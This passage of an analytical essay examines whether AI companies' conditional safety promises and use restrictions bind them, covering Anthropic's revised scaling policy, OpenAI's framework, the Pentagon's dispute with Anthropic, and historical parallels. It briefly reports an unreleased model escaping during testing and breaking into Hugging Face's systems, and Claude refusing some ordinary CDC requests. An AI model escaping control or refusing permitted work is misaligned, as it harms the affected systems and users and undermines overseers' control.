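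Its last reason was that one company might be unable to meet the highest levels. It cited a report in which RAND, an American research institute, judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable governments was "currently not possible". Under the old policy, a company that reached those levels might have had to stop training for years. Anthropic also mentioned "heightened competition" in a statement quoted by Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

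In the formula, G had grown from the cost of some extra safeguards to nearly the value of the whole business. Anthropic says it could have kept the promise in form by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but chose not to. That counts in its favour, because outsiders would have found a weakened standard harder to notice than a deleted one. It also changed the policy before reaching those levels, so it never broke the old pause clause. But if a company can withdraw a conditional promise whenever the condition is close to being met, the promise gives very little assurance about the situation it was made for.

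### Whether anyone was bound

People who had followed the policy disagreed about whether Anthropic had broken its word. Holden Karnofsky, who works at the company, defended the new version in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He conceded that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that this was the company's fault. The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens.

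A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that the impression had come from Anthropic's own staff. The commenter wrote that employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy did bind them, and that several had contrasted it with vaguer promises that nobody should rely on. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything.

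Karnofsky is right about the text, but the commenter's complaint is about the promise's purpose. If employees used the policy to reassure critics or attract colleagues, Anthropic got the benefits of a binding promise while remaining free to change the policy. Odysseus told his crew to ignore him if he begged them to untie him. Anthropic didn't take a similar precaution, since its board can change the policy after consulting a trust that the company set up.

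The promise did have effects while it lasted. Anthropic says it pushed the company to build filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, though this is Anthropic's assessment of its own work. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require them. A company that operates in those places can't exempt itself from the laws by changing its own policy.

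### Promises that depend on rivals

Ten months before Anthropic's change, OpenAI had written an exception into its framework that depends on what competitors do. *Preparedness Framework v2*, from April 2025, requires safeguards for a "Critical" model during development as well as before release. But OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It says it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

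The argument for letting a company relax its safeguards when a rival releases a dangerous system without them is that safeguards achieve little if customers can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. Yet such a clause applies just when keeping the promise has become expensive, and it gives every company an interest in pointing out its rivals' lapses. If several companies adopted the clause, one careless release could lower the standard for all of them. OpenAI's condition that it must stay safer than the rival would slow that decline, but the company decides for itself whether it has met the condition.

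Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), firmly commits the company to delay in two situations that depend on where its competitors stand. Both involve models powerful enough to replace Anthropic's entire research staff or to speed up AI progress dramatically. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for the model's safety. It will then delay until it can match them.

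Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation Anthropic's leaders say they fear. In that case, the company promises only that it "would strongly consider pausing". It argues that if it stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This may be correct, depending on how much one company's pause slows everyone else. But Anthropic knew it had rivals when it made the original promise in 2023, so it could have made the same argument then. It had hoped that governments and other companies would join in.

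The revision is also in tension with the Seoul promise, which made no exception for what rivals were doing. Anthropic can correctly answer that the companies were always free to revise their thresholds.

### The first models to reach the thresholds

One of these conditional promises was tested in August 2026. OpenAI had preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking, and another unreleased model had escaped during testing and broken into Hugging Face's systems. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused about two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release and put its largest training run on hold. It also required a new kind of monitoring for its most capable training runs, which adds roughly 20% to the computing each run needs. OpenAI had not been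 monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first of the company's models to meet the threshold, and said that this called for stronger safeguards. This is evidence for the defenders of such promises, because OpenAI could have judged that the model fell just short, but instead applied the label and accepted the delay and the extra computing.

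But OpenAI also announced in August that it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching thresholds it had mostly written in 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading of the 2025 version, had noted that the company hadn't yet specified how it would respond to a Critical model. The company therefore decided what the promise required after it had a model it wanted to release. A new framework could be stricter or looser than the old one, but OpenAI will have written it knowing what its models can do and what it gives up by adopting each safeguard.

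OpenAI has since argued that it shouldn't have to accept such losses alone. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes a late-November post in which OpenAI called for common thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards work. The company said that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground, and that its own pause in training had put it at a competitive disadvantage. Common rules would reduce G, because a company that obeyed them would no longer lose customers to rivals that were exempt.

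Anthropic then paused the general release of new advanced models, although it was under no clear obligation to do so. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay on 30 November 2026, saying it was meant to let the company's safety and security work catch up (Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The delay to its latest model is to last six weeks, but Amodei may extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

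Like Google's withdrawal from the drone contest, Anthropic's pause came after the company had removed the promise that might have required it. Managers sometimes hold back because they think they should, whatever their policies say. The pause may also have cost Anthropic less than expected. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news, so at least some investors seem to have thought that caution was good for business, or that six weeks would do no harm. They might react differently to a year's delay, particularly if a rival released an equally capable model in the meantime.

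## Can a seller control what a buyer does with the technology?

A company that never weakens its promise can still fail to keep it if the promise is about what its customers do. To enforce a use restriction, a seller has to find out when a customer breaks it and be able to stop them. Spyware companies ran into this problem before AI companies did.

### NSO Group and its vetted customers

NSO Group, an Israeli company, makes Pegasus, a program that takes over a mobile phone. The operator can read the owner's messages, listen through the microphone and track the phone's location. Some versions infect a phone without the owner tapping on anything. NSO said it sold Pegasus only to government agencies it had vetted, and only for fighting terrorism and serious crime. Israel's defence ministry also had to license each export.

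In July 2021 Amnesty International and a group of news organizations led by Forbidden Stories, a French non-profit, published an investigation that drew on a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers. They believed NSO's customers had chosen the numbers as possible targets. The owners included more than 180 journalists, as well as activists, lawyers and politicians. NSO denied that this was a list of its customers' targets. A number on the list doesn't prove that anyone attacked the phone, so Amnesty's technicians examined 67 of the phones and found signs of Pegasus on 37, though some of the attacks had apparently failed. The sample was too small and selective to show how common such abuse was, but it showed that customers had aimed Pegasus at journalists and human rights activists.

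NSO said it didn't operate Pegasus for its customers and couldn't see whom they targeted. It depended on others to notice abuse. After a complaint, it could demand the customer's records and cut off the customer's access, and documents from a later lawsuit showed that it had disconnected ten customers for abuse.

NSO also built one limit into Pegasus, which it said could not attack phones with American numbers. In December 2021 Reuters reported that someone had used NSO's spyware against at least nine US State Department employees who were based in Uganda or worked on issues related to the country. Their phones had foreign numbers, so the block did not protect them. A built-in limit doesn't depend on the customer's honesty, but it covers only what the software can recognize, which here was a phone's number and not its owner's nationality.

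A month earlier the US Commerce Department had put NSO on its Entity List, so American companies needed a licence to supply it with technology. The department justified the listing by saying that foreign governments that bought NSO's tools had used them against journalists, activists, academics and embassy workers.

WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, sued NSO in 2019 over attacks on about 1,400 of its users. NSO argued that it shared the legal immunity of the governments it worked for, but American courts disagreed, and in December 2024 a federal judge, Phyllis Hamilton, found the company liable for hacking. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $445,000 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages. That October, Hamilton found the punitive award excessive and cut it to nine times the compensation, or about $4 million. According to trial testimony, NSO's standard price for a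 European government was $7 million for the ability to hack 15 phones at once, so the reduced penalty was less than the price of one such sale. Hamilton also barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again, which may cost the company far more. NSO had argued that such an order could put it out of business.

### What the three AI companies agreed with the Pentagon

AI companies that sell to the Pentagon are also selling to a government, and this one writes some of the rules their contracts refer to. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all tried to exclude much the same uses, but with different wording and means of enforcement.

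| Company | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | Means of stopping a forbidden use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No mass surveillance | No lethal autonomous warfare | No technical means after delivery |
| OpenAI | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" | No independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Cloud-only access, its own filters and cleared staff; can end the contract |
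| Google | The system "should not be used for" it | The system "should not be used for" them | No veto over lawful operations |

Anthropic had the firmest wording. Its usage policy for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive hacking, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But the company had no technical means of enforcing either ban. The finished model runs on systems Anthropic can't enter, so the company can't read the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or shut it down. A monitoring tool on the government version scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the tool can't block anything.

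In that respect Anthropic had less control than NSO, which could at least disconnect a customer. Anthropic relied on the Pentagon's promises and on whatever caution it had trained into the model before delivery.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Pentagon's new name, allows the military to use the company's models "for all lawful purposes", a phrase that Anthropic had refused to accept. OpenAI also announced three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. To enforce them, it provides its models only through the cloud, runs its own filters, and keeps employees with security clearances involved in the work. It says this lets it check for itself whether the Pentagon has crossed a line. It also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running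 on the weapon itself, which the contract doesn't provide.

These controls would probably catch some misuse. A drone that has lost its radio link could not consult a model in a data centre, although a drone with a reliable connection might. Surveillance is harder to recognize, because an analyst who asks a model to match two lists of names may not mention where the lists came from or whether the people on them are Americans. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if it found a breach, but that would be a drastic response to one improper search, and OpenAI would lose the business.

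Google, which had deleted its own rule against weapons a year earlier, accepted the loosest wording of the three. Press reports of its April 2026 deal quote a statement that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, but the deal gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. "Should not" is weaker than "shall not", which lawyers normally use for a prohibition. Even if a court treated the statement as binding, Google would have to persuade it after the fact, probably without seeing the evidence, that the operation was forbidden.

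### Wording that moves with the law

OpenAI's limits also depend on what the law and the Pentagon's own policies require. Its contract bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If the Pentagon decided that a certain type of drone no longer needed human control, Anthropic's ban would still cover that drone, but OpenAI's clause, read literally, would not. The Pentagon writes the policy, so it wouldn't have to ask OpenAI before changing it.

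OpenAI says this reading is wrong because the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits. Katrina Mulligan, who runs its national security partnerships, said the company had intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that the published wording of OpenAI's contract doesn't fix the law at the date of signing. The contract cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons of 25 January 2023, but they read that sentence as a description of the testing the directive requires, not as a promise to follow the 2023 version for ever. Companies that want to fix the law can ask for a "freezing clause", which appears mainly in international investment agreements. OpenAI's published text has none, though Howard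 and Versweyveld acknowledge that OpenAI may have one it hasn't published.

They also cite two Supreme Court cases. In 1871 a railroad gave an injured couple, the Mottleys, free passes for life. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and the court ruled in 1911 that the railroad no longer had to honour its promise. In a 1996 case, savings banks had agreed to comply with "all applicable" regulations, and the court held that this included regulations adopted later.

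The Mottleys' case is weaker support than it looks, because it shows that nobody can enforce a contract to do what Congress has since banned, whereas OpenAI's critics fear that the government will permit something that is now banned. A buyer can agree to do less than the law allows, as the Pentagon did for two years under Anthropic's policy. OpenAI could have asked for a fixed limit, so the disagreement is about what its contract says. On that point Howard and Versweyveld have the better argument. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, described the language that follows "all lawful use" as mostly "window dressing", and Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, agreed.

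On 2 March, three days after reaching its deal with the Pentagon, OpenAI published an amendment on surveillance. It forbids the Pentagon to intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon accepts that this covers deliberately tracking people with personal data bought from commercial brokers. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services.

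The amendment closes a large gap, since the government can often buy such data legally and the original text did not mention it. But the new clause begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which may again make it depend on future law. It also covers only intentional surveillance, and an analyst studying a foreign suspect's contacts might learn a lot about Americans without intending to. OpenAI announced no change to the weapons clause.

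### The ultimatum to Anthropic

Anthropic had sold its AI model, Claude, to the Pentagon on its own terms since 2024. In the autumn of 2025, while the two sides were discussing adding Claude to a new Pentagon platform, the Pentagon asked the company to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two bans, one concerning lethal autonomous weapons and the other surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that surveillance law had not anticipated AI. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept these terms.

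On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, Pentagon contractors and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The second threat implied that the Pentagon needed a product that the first treated as too dangerous to use.

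Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next day, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even outside defence work. He also said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

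Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March under two laws that let the government exclude risky suppliers of information technology. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reported only one known earlier use of these powers, a 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties, and no known earlier designation of an American company. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

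### Could Claude fail in the middle of a war?

Michael gave the Pentagon's official reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and called the model a "black box controlled by a hostile party". Government lawyers later backed away from the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model it had already delivered. The company had shown that it couldn't, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. The lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter a model before delivery.

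The Pentagon also argued that, even without sabotage, a model can refuse a task because of how its maker trained it. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic had to help fix the problem, and an army can't easily get that kind of help in the middle of a battle.

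Michael also complained that Anthropic's leaders, at a meeting in December, had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to either ban. He said an Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, in a remark to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and nothing in the court record shows that Anthropic tried to stop it. Still, commanders have good reason to prefer another supplier if they might have to call a software company for permission during an attack.

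It is less clear that this made Anthropic a special danger. The government conceded in court that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. The Pentagon also signed a contract with OpenAI, whose filters act on requests as they arrive and so seem to give it a more direct way to interrupt an operation than Anthropic had. The fear that a model will refuse in mid-battle is a reason to test models thoroughly and keep a spare, but it doesn't explain why a contractor that makes army boots should have to stop using Claude to write its invoices.

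### Judge Lin's rulings

Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March but left the Pentagon free to drop Claude. She wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

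On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. The law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and Lin found that Anthropic did not fit that description. She also found that the government had skipped steps the law requires and had punished the company without giving it a proper chance to respond. She found nothing in the law that would let Hegseth stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

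Lin's most serious finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. The Pentagon had accepted the same two bans for two years, during which it gave the company a top secret clearance and a contract worth up to $200 million. Officials first mentioned a supply-chain risk after the dispute had reached the newspapers. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press." Lin also pointed out that the government later discussed using Anthropic's new Mythos model for sensitive work, which she thought inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

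### The appeal court's ruling

The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which on 8 April declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. On 25 September it ruled against Anthropic two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for regarding Claude as a risk. He noted that Anthropic admitted building restrictions into the model, and that these had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. The argument over the military operation had also left Pentagon officials unsure whether Claude would do what they needed. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

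The D.C. Circuit disagreed with Lin partly because it was applying a different law. That law, passed in 2018, covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that the list describes hostile acts, so "manipulate" must mean one too. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority relied on dictionary definitions, under which "manipulate" can simply mean to control skilfully. On that reading, what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

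The courts also disagreed about the facts. Katsas accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's campaigning for AI safety, but he saw no sign that the campaigning had caused the designation. In the extract published in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he points out that the Pentagon hired Anthropic even though the company had argued for limits on AI since its founding. The Pentagon also kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI weapons in January 2026. It made the designation only after Anthropic had finally refused the contract term.

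Amodei's statement of 26 February was both Anthropic's final position in the negotiation and a public criticism of the government, so each court could fit the timeline to its conclusion. Katsas's account explains why years of campaigning had brought no punishment, but it explains less well why Michael's memo explicitly complains about the press coverage. His account also fits poorly with the government's fear that Anthropic might secretly alter its models before delivery, whatever the contract said, since signing would not have removed that danger.

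The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had given Anthropic a fair enough hearing by notifying it promptly and letting it contest the decision afterwards. The 2018 law allows the government to act first in urgent national security cases.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had written the law to deal with "nefarious actors" who use deception. That was enough to decide the case for Anthropic, so she did not address the question about speech. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable would pose "not only a risk but a certainty of manipulating" the product. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also thinks the majority relied too heavily on a dictionary, and that the record of what Congress said about the law points to a different kind of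 threat.

A restriction that the seller can't enforce, like Anthropic's, depends on the buyer's good faith. But if Henderson is right about the consequences of the ruling, the more effectively a seller can enforce a restriction, the more easily the Pentagon can describe the seller as a supply-chain risk. Companies can still refuse to sell to the Pentagon at all, so the ruling threatens use restrictions more than abstention promises. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, warns that the ruling creates uncertainty for any commercial firm that wants to work with the military. AFPI, a think tank that filed the only outside brief on the government's side, replies that a supplier should not expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

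### The cost to Anthropic

Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures could eliminate between half and all of its defence-related revenue and cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers had contacted the company in alarm. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

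The company made the forecast itself and assumed that the ban on federal agencies and the wider ban on contractors would stay in force, but Lin suspended both within a month. The surviving designation affects Pentagon work, and Anthropic says that it too has cost billions. But in April the appeal judges described "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

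Even a loss of $2 billion would be ten times the most Anthropic could have earned from its Pentagon contract, and other suppliers will probably remember the case for that difference.

### Since the September ruling

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, warning that companies could now be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The government has appealed against Lin's March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C.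 Circuit had ruled.

A defence bill that Congress was considering in July could make much of the argument irrelevant. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that the bill would forbid the government to designate an American company as a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms. This would protect a supplier that insists on limits, but it wouldn't oblige the Pentagon to buy from one. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by September the Pentagon had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models.

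The government has also begun to restrict the kind of technical control OpenAI relies on. Constantin reports that a presidential memo in June barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approves first. OpenAI says it has full discretion over its filters and will update them to protect its red lines. If an update blocked a military request the model used to answer, the Pentagon could argue that OpenAI had degraded the model without permission.

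## Does refusing matter if someone else will build it?

Anthropic says that refusing the Pentagon's terms has cost it billions of dollars, yet within months other companies had taken over most of its classified work. If a buyer can get the same thing elsewhere, the company that refuses loses money and the harm happens anyway. This is the substitution objection, and it applies even to a company that keeps its promise.

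### How much harm a refusal averts

A developer that keeps its promise prevents only the harm that rivals would not cause anyway, plus any harm that would have happened before they caught up.

Suppose a company could sell police a surveillance system that would lead to 100 wrongful arrests a year for ten years. The company refuses, and rivals immediately supply 90% of what it would have sold. Their systems lead to 90 wrongful arrests a year, so the refusal prevents 10 a year, or 100 over the decade.

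If the rivals instead need three years to build a working system, the refusal prevents all 300 wrongful arrests in those years and another 10 a year for the remaining seven. That makes 370, nearly four times as many as with no delay, although the rivals end up with the same 90% of the market. The delay also gives legislators time to act. If it creates a 20% chance that they ban such systems by the end of the third year, the expected number of arrests prevented rises to 496.

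A refusal can also make things worse. If the rivals' system is less accurate and leads to 20% more wrongful arrests per sale, the rivals cause 108 a year where the first company would have caused 100. Over the decade, the refusal then adds 80 wrongful arrests if there is no delay, but still prevents 244 with the three-year delay.

Real developers have to guess at all these figures, and the guess about rivals is usually the hardest.

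### The committee that advised against the hydrogen bomb

American officials had to make such a guess in the autumn of 1949. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb that August, and the physicist Edward Teller and his allies wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super". An atomic bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms (fission). A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to fuse light atoms, and its designers can make it almost as powerful as they like by adding cheap fuel.

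The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, asked its General Advisory Committee for advice. The committee's chairman, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, and another member, Enrico Fermi, had built the first nuclear reactor.

All eight members of the General Advisory Committee who met on 29 and 30 October 1949 opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", even though they gave a concerted effort "a better than even chance" of producing one within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949). In the same report, they asked for more fission material and more atomic bombs for battlefield use, so they did not oppose nuclear weapons in general.

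Six of the eight, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to commit itself unconditionally not to develop the Super. They wrote that it "might become a weapon of genocide", because its only advantage over an atomic bomb was that it could devastate a vast area full of civilians. They conceded that the Soviets might well succeed in building one, but wrote that "our undertaking it will not prove a deterrent to them". If the Soviets used a Super, they argued, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. They also hoped that American restraint would set an example.

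Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed a separate opinion. They called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. The American commitment would depend on the Soviet reply. They didn't think the pledge needed inspectors, because a country would have to test such a bomb before relying on it, and other countries could probably detect the test from a distance.

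Even the majority may not have meant to refuse forever. When government lawyers questioned Oppenheimer in 1954, he said the committee had told the commission that its opposition could not be "unqualified and permanent", according to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*. But he admitted that the majority's text opposed the whole programme, not just a rushed version.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that American restraint "will not prevent the development of such a weapon elsewhere", and President Truman found their paper persuasive. On 31 January 1950 he met his three chosen advisers for seven minutes and asked, "Can the Russians do it?" They nodded, and he concluded that "we have no choice". McGeorge Bundy, later national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, described the decision in The New York Review of Books in 1982.

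Truman's question doesn't settle whether refusing mattered, because each government was arming itself. When a company turns down a contract, a rival gets it, but an American hydrogen bomb would not replace a Soviet one. Even if the Soviets were certain to build theirs, American restraint would leave the world with one hydrogen bomb arsenal instead of two. The main issue was how dangerous it would be to face that arsenal with only atomic bombs, which the committee had answered.

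### What restraint would have cost

The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952. It released as much energy as 10 million tons of TNT (10 megatons), but it weighed more than 50 tons, and the first practical versions followed in March 1954. The Soviet Union tested a 400-kiloton bomb in August 1953 that used some fusion but could not be scaled up to megatons, and then a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

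Herbert York used these dates to estimate what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. York was hardly a natural opponent of the weapon, having been the first director of Livermore, the laboratory the government opened in 1952 to compete with Los Alamos in designing hydrogen bombs. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), he assumed that the Soviets would have ignored American restraint, and that the United States would have started a crash programme as soon as it detected their test of August 1953. By then American physicists would have had better computers and the results of smaller fusion experiments. York expected them to test a hydrogen bomb between September 1955 and April 1956.

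York considered what would have happened if the United States had not tested its bomb in 1952. In his "worst plausible" case, the Soviets would still have tested theirs in November 1955, as they did, and the two countries would have been roughly level. He thought it more likely that the Soviet bomb would have come in 1957 or 1958. The American test had shown Soviet scientists that a far more powerful design existed, and the fallout may have given them clues to it. Without the test, they would have had to come up with the idea on their own.

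In both cases the United States would have kept a large lead in atomic bombs. *What If Truman Hadn't Ordered the H-bomb Crash Program?* (Wellerstein, 2012) puts the 1955 stockpiles at 3,057 American weapons and 200 Soviet ones. The Americans also had a 500-kiloton fission bomb, more powerful than anything the Soviets tested before November 1955.

If York is right, American restraint would have delayed the world's first hydrogen bomb by about three years without much military risk. He also saw a chance, though much less than 50%, that Eisenhower and Khrushchev would have used the time to agree on limits, since both were more interested in arms control than Truman and Stalin had been.

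Gennady Gorelik, a historian of Soviet physics, thinks Teller judged the Soviet Union better than the committee did. *“Different minds” in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story* (Gorelik, 2020) reports that Soviet physicists had been working on a hydrogen bomb since 1946. Stalin's government stepped up the work after a report from the spy Klaus Fuchs in June 1948, 19 months before Truman's decision. Gorelik also quotes Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb and later won the Nobel Peace Prize as a dissident. Sakharov wrote in 1989 that Stalin would have taken any American pause for a trick or for "stupidity or weakness", and would have exploited it.

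Sakharov's testimony largely undermines the committee's hope that Stalin would follow an American example. It weakens York's argument less, because York had assumed that the Soviets would press on regardless. Gorelik himself reports that the Soviets kept working on one hopeless design until the end of 1953, a year after the American test, and found the successful one only later. That fits York's guess that the Soviets would have been slower without the test, but historians still dispute when and how they got the idea for the successful design. The Soviets later said they had bungled their analysis of the test's fallout.

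Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, largely accepts York's conclusion but doubts one of its assumptions. Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found the working American design in March 1951, during the crash programme, and might not have found it so soon without one. Physicists who knew the work disagreed about how much luck was involved. Hans Bethe called the discovery "largely accidental", but Teller said that a serious effort could have produced the bomb by 1947. If Bethe was right, York had no firm basis for expecting an American bomb by 1956, but nobody could have counted on a Soviet one by then either.

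Bundy found York's argument "persuasive technically, but not politically". He thought no president could have held back and then survived the news of an apparent Soviet breakthrough. He believed Truman made the right decision given the choice his advisers presented. But he blamed the advisers for never presenting Fermi and Rabi's idea, which he thought they could have developed into a ban on testing hydrogen bombs. Each side could have watched for the other's tests without sending inspectors, and both could have continued their theoretical work. Bundy admitted that Stalin might have refused. Still, such an offer deals with the substitution objection better than an unconditional promise, because it gives the rival a reason to stop too.

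### Face recognition and the police

In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer, three large companies stopped selling face recognition to the police or promised not to. On 8 June IBM (2020) told Congress that it "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software". Two days later Amazon suspended police use of its product, Rekognition, for a year. The next day, Microsoft promised not to sell to American police departments until Congress passed a law "grounded in human rights", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020).

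IBM seemed to promise the most, since it set no end date and did not limit its withdrawal to the police. But its promise covered only "general purpose" software, so it could still build a system for a particular customer. Amazon promised only a pause. Microsoft gave up no existing business, because it wasn't selling the software to any American police departments.

Three years later, IBM took a £54.7 million contract to build a biometric system for the British Home Office. The contract runs until June 2028, according to the Home Office's *Biometric Matcher Platform and associated Services* (2023). Wilding reports in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* that the system will eventually let police match a photograph against a database of faces. In September 2020 IBM had described this kind of search as the one "most likely to be used for mass surveillance, racial profiling" and other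 abuses. The company replied that the British system is not general purpose and can't pick faces out of video of a crowd. That fits the wording of its promise, but hardly the impression the promise gave. TechSpot reports that the post announcing the promise had already disappeared from IBM's website in early 2022.

In May 2021 Amazon removed the time limit from its pause on police use of Rekognition, its facial recognition software, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon extends police facial recognition moratorium*. In 2024 it said it was still keeping its word, but a former employee claimed in a British lawsuit that it had sold Rekognition to police in the UK (Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*).

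Microsoft has kept its promise in its contracts. In September 2026 its licensing terms still barred customers from using its face recognition service by or for "a police department in the United States". The equivalent rule in its *AI code of conduct* covers only state and local police, not federal agencies. Microsoft has also turned away at least one customer, a California police department that wanted to identify people in real time through body cameras and dashboard cameras (Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*).

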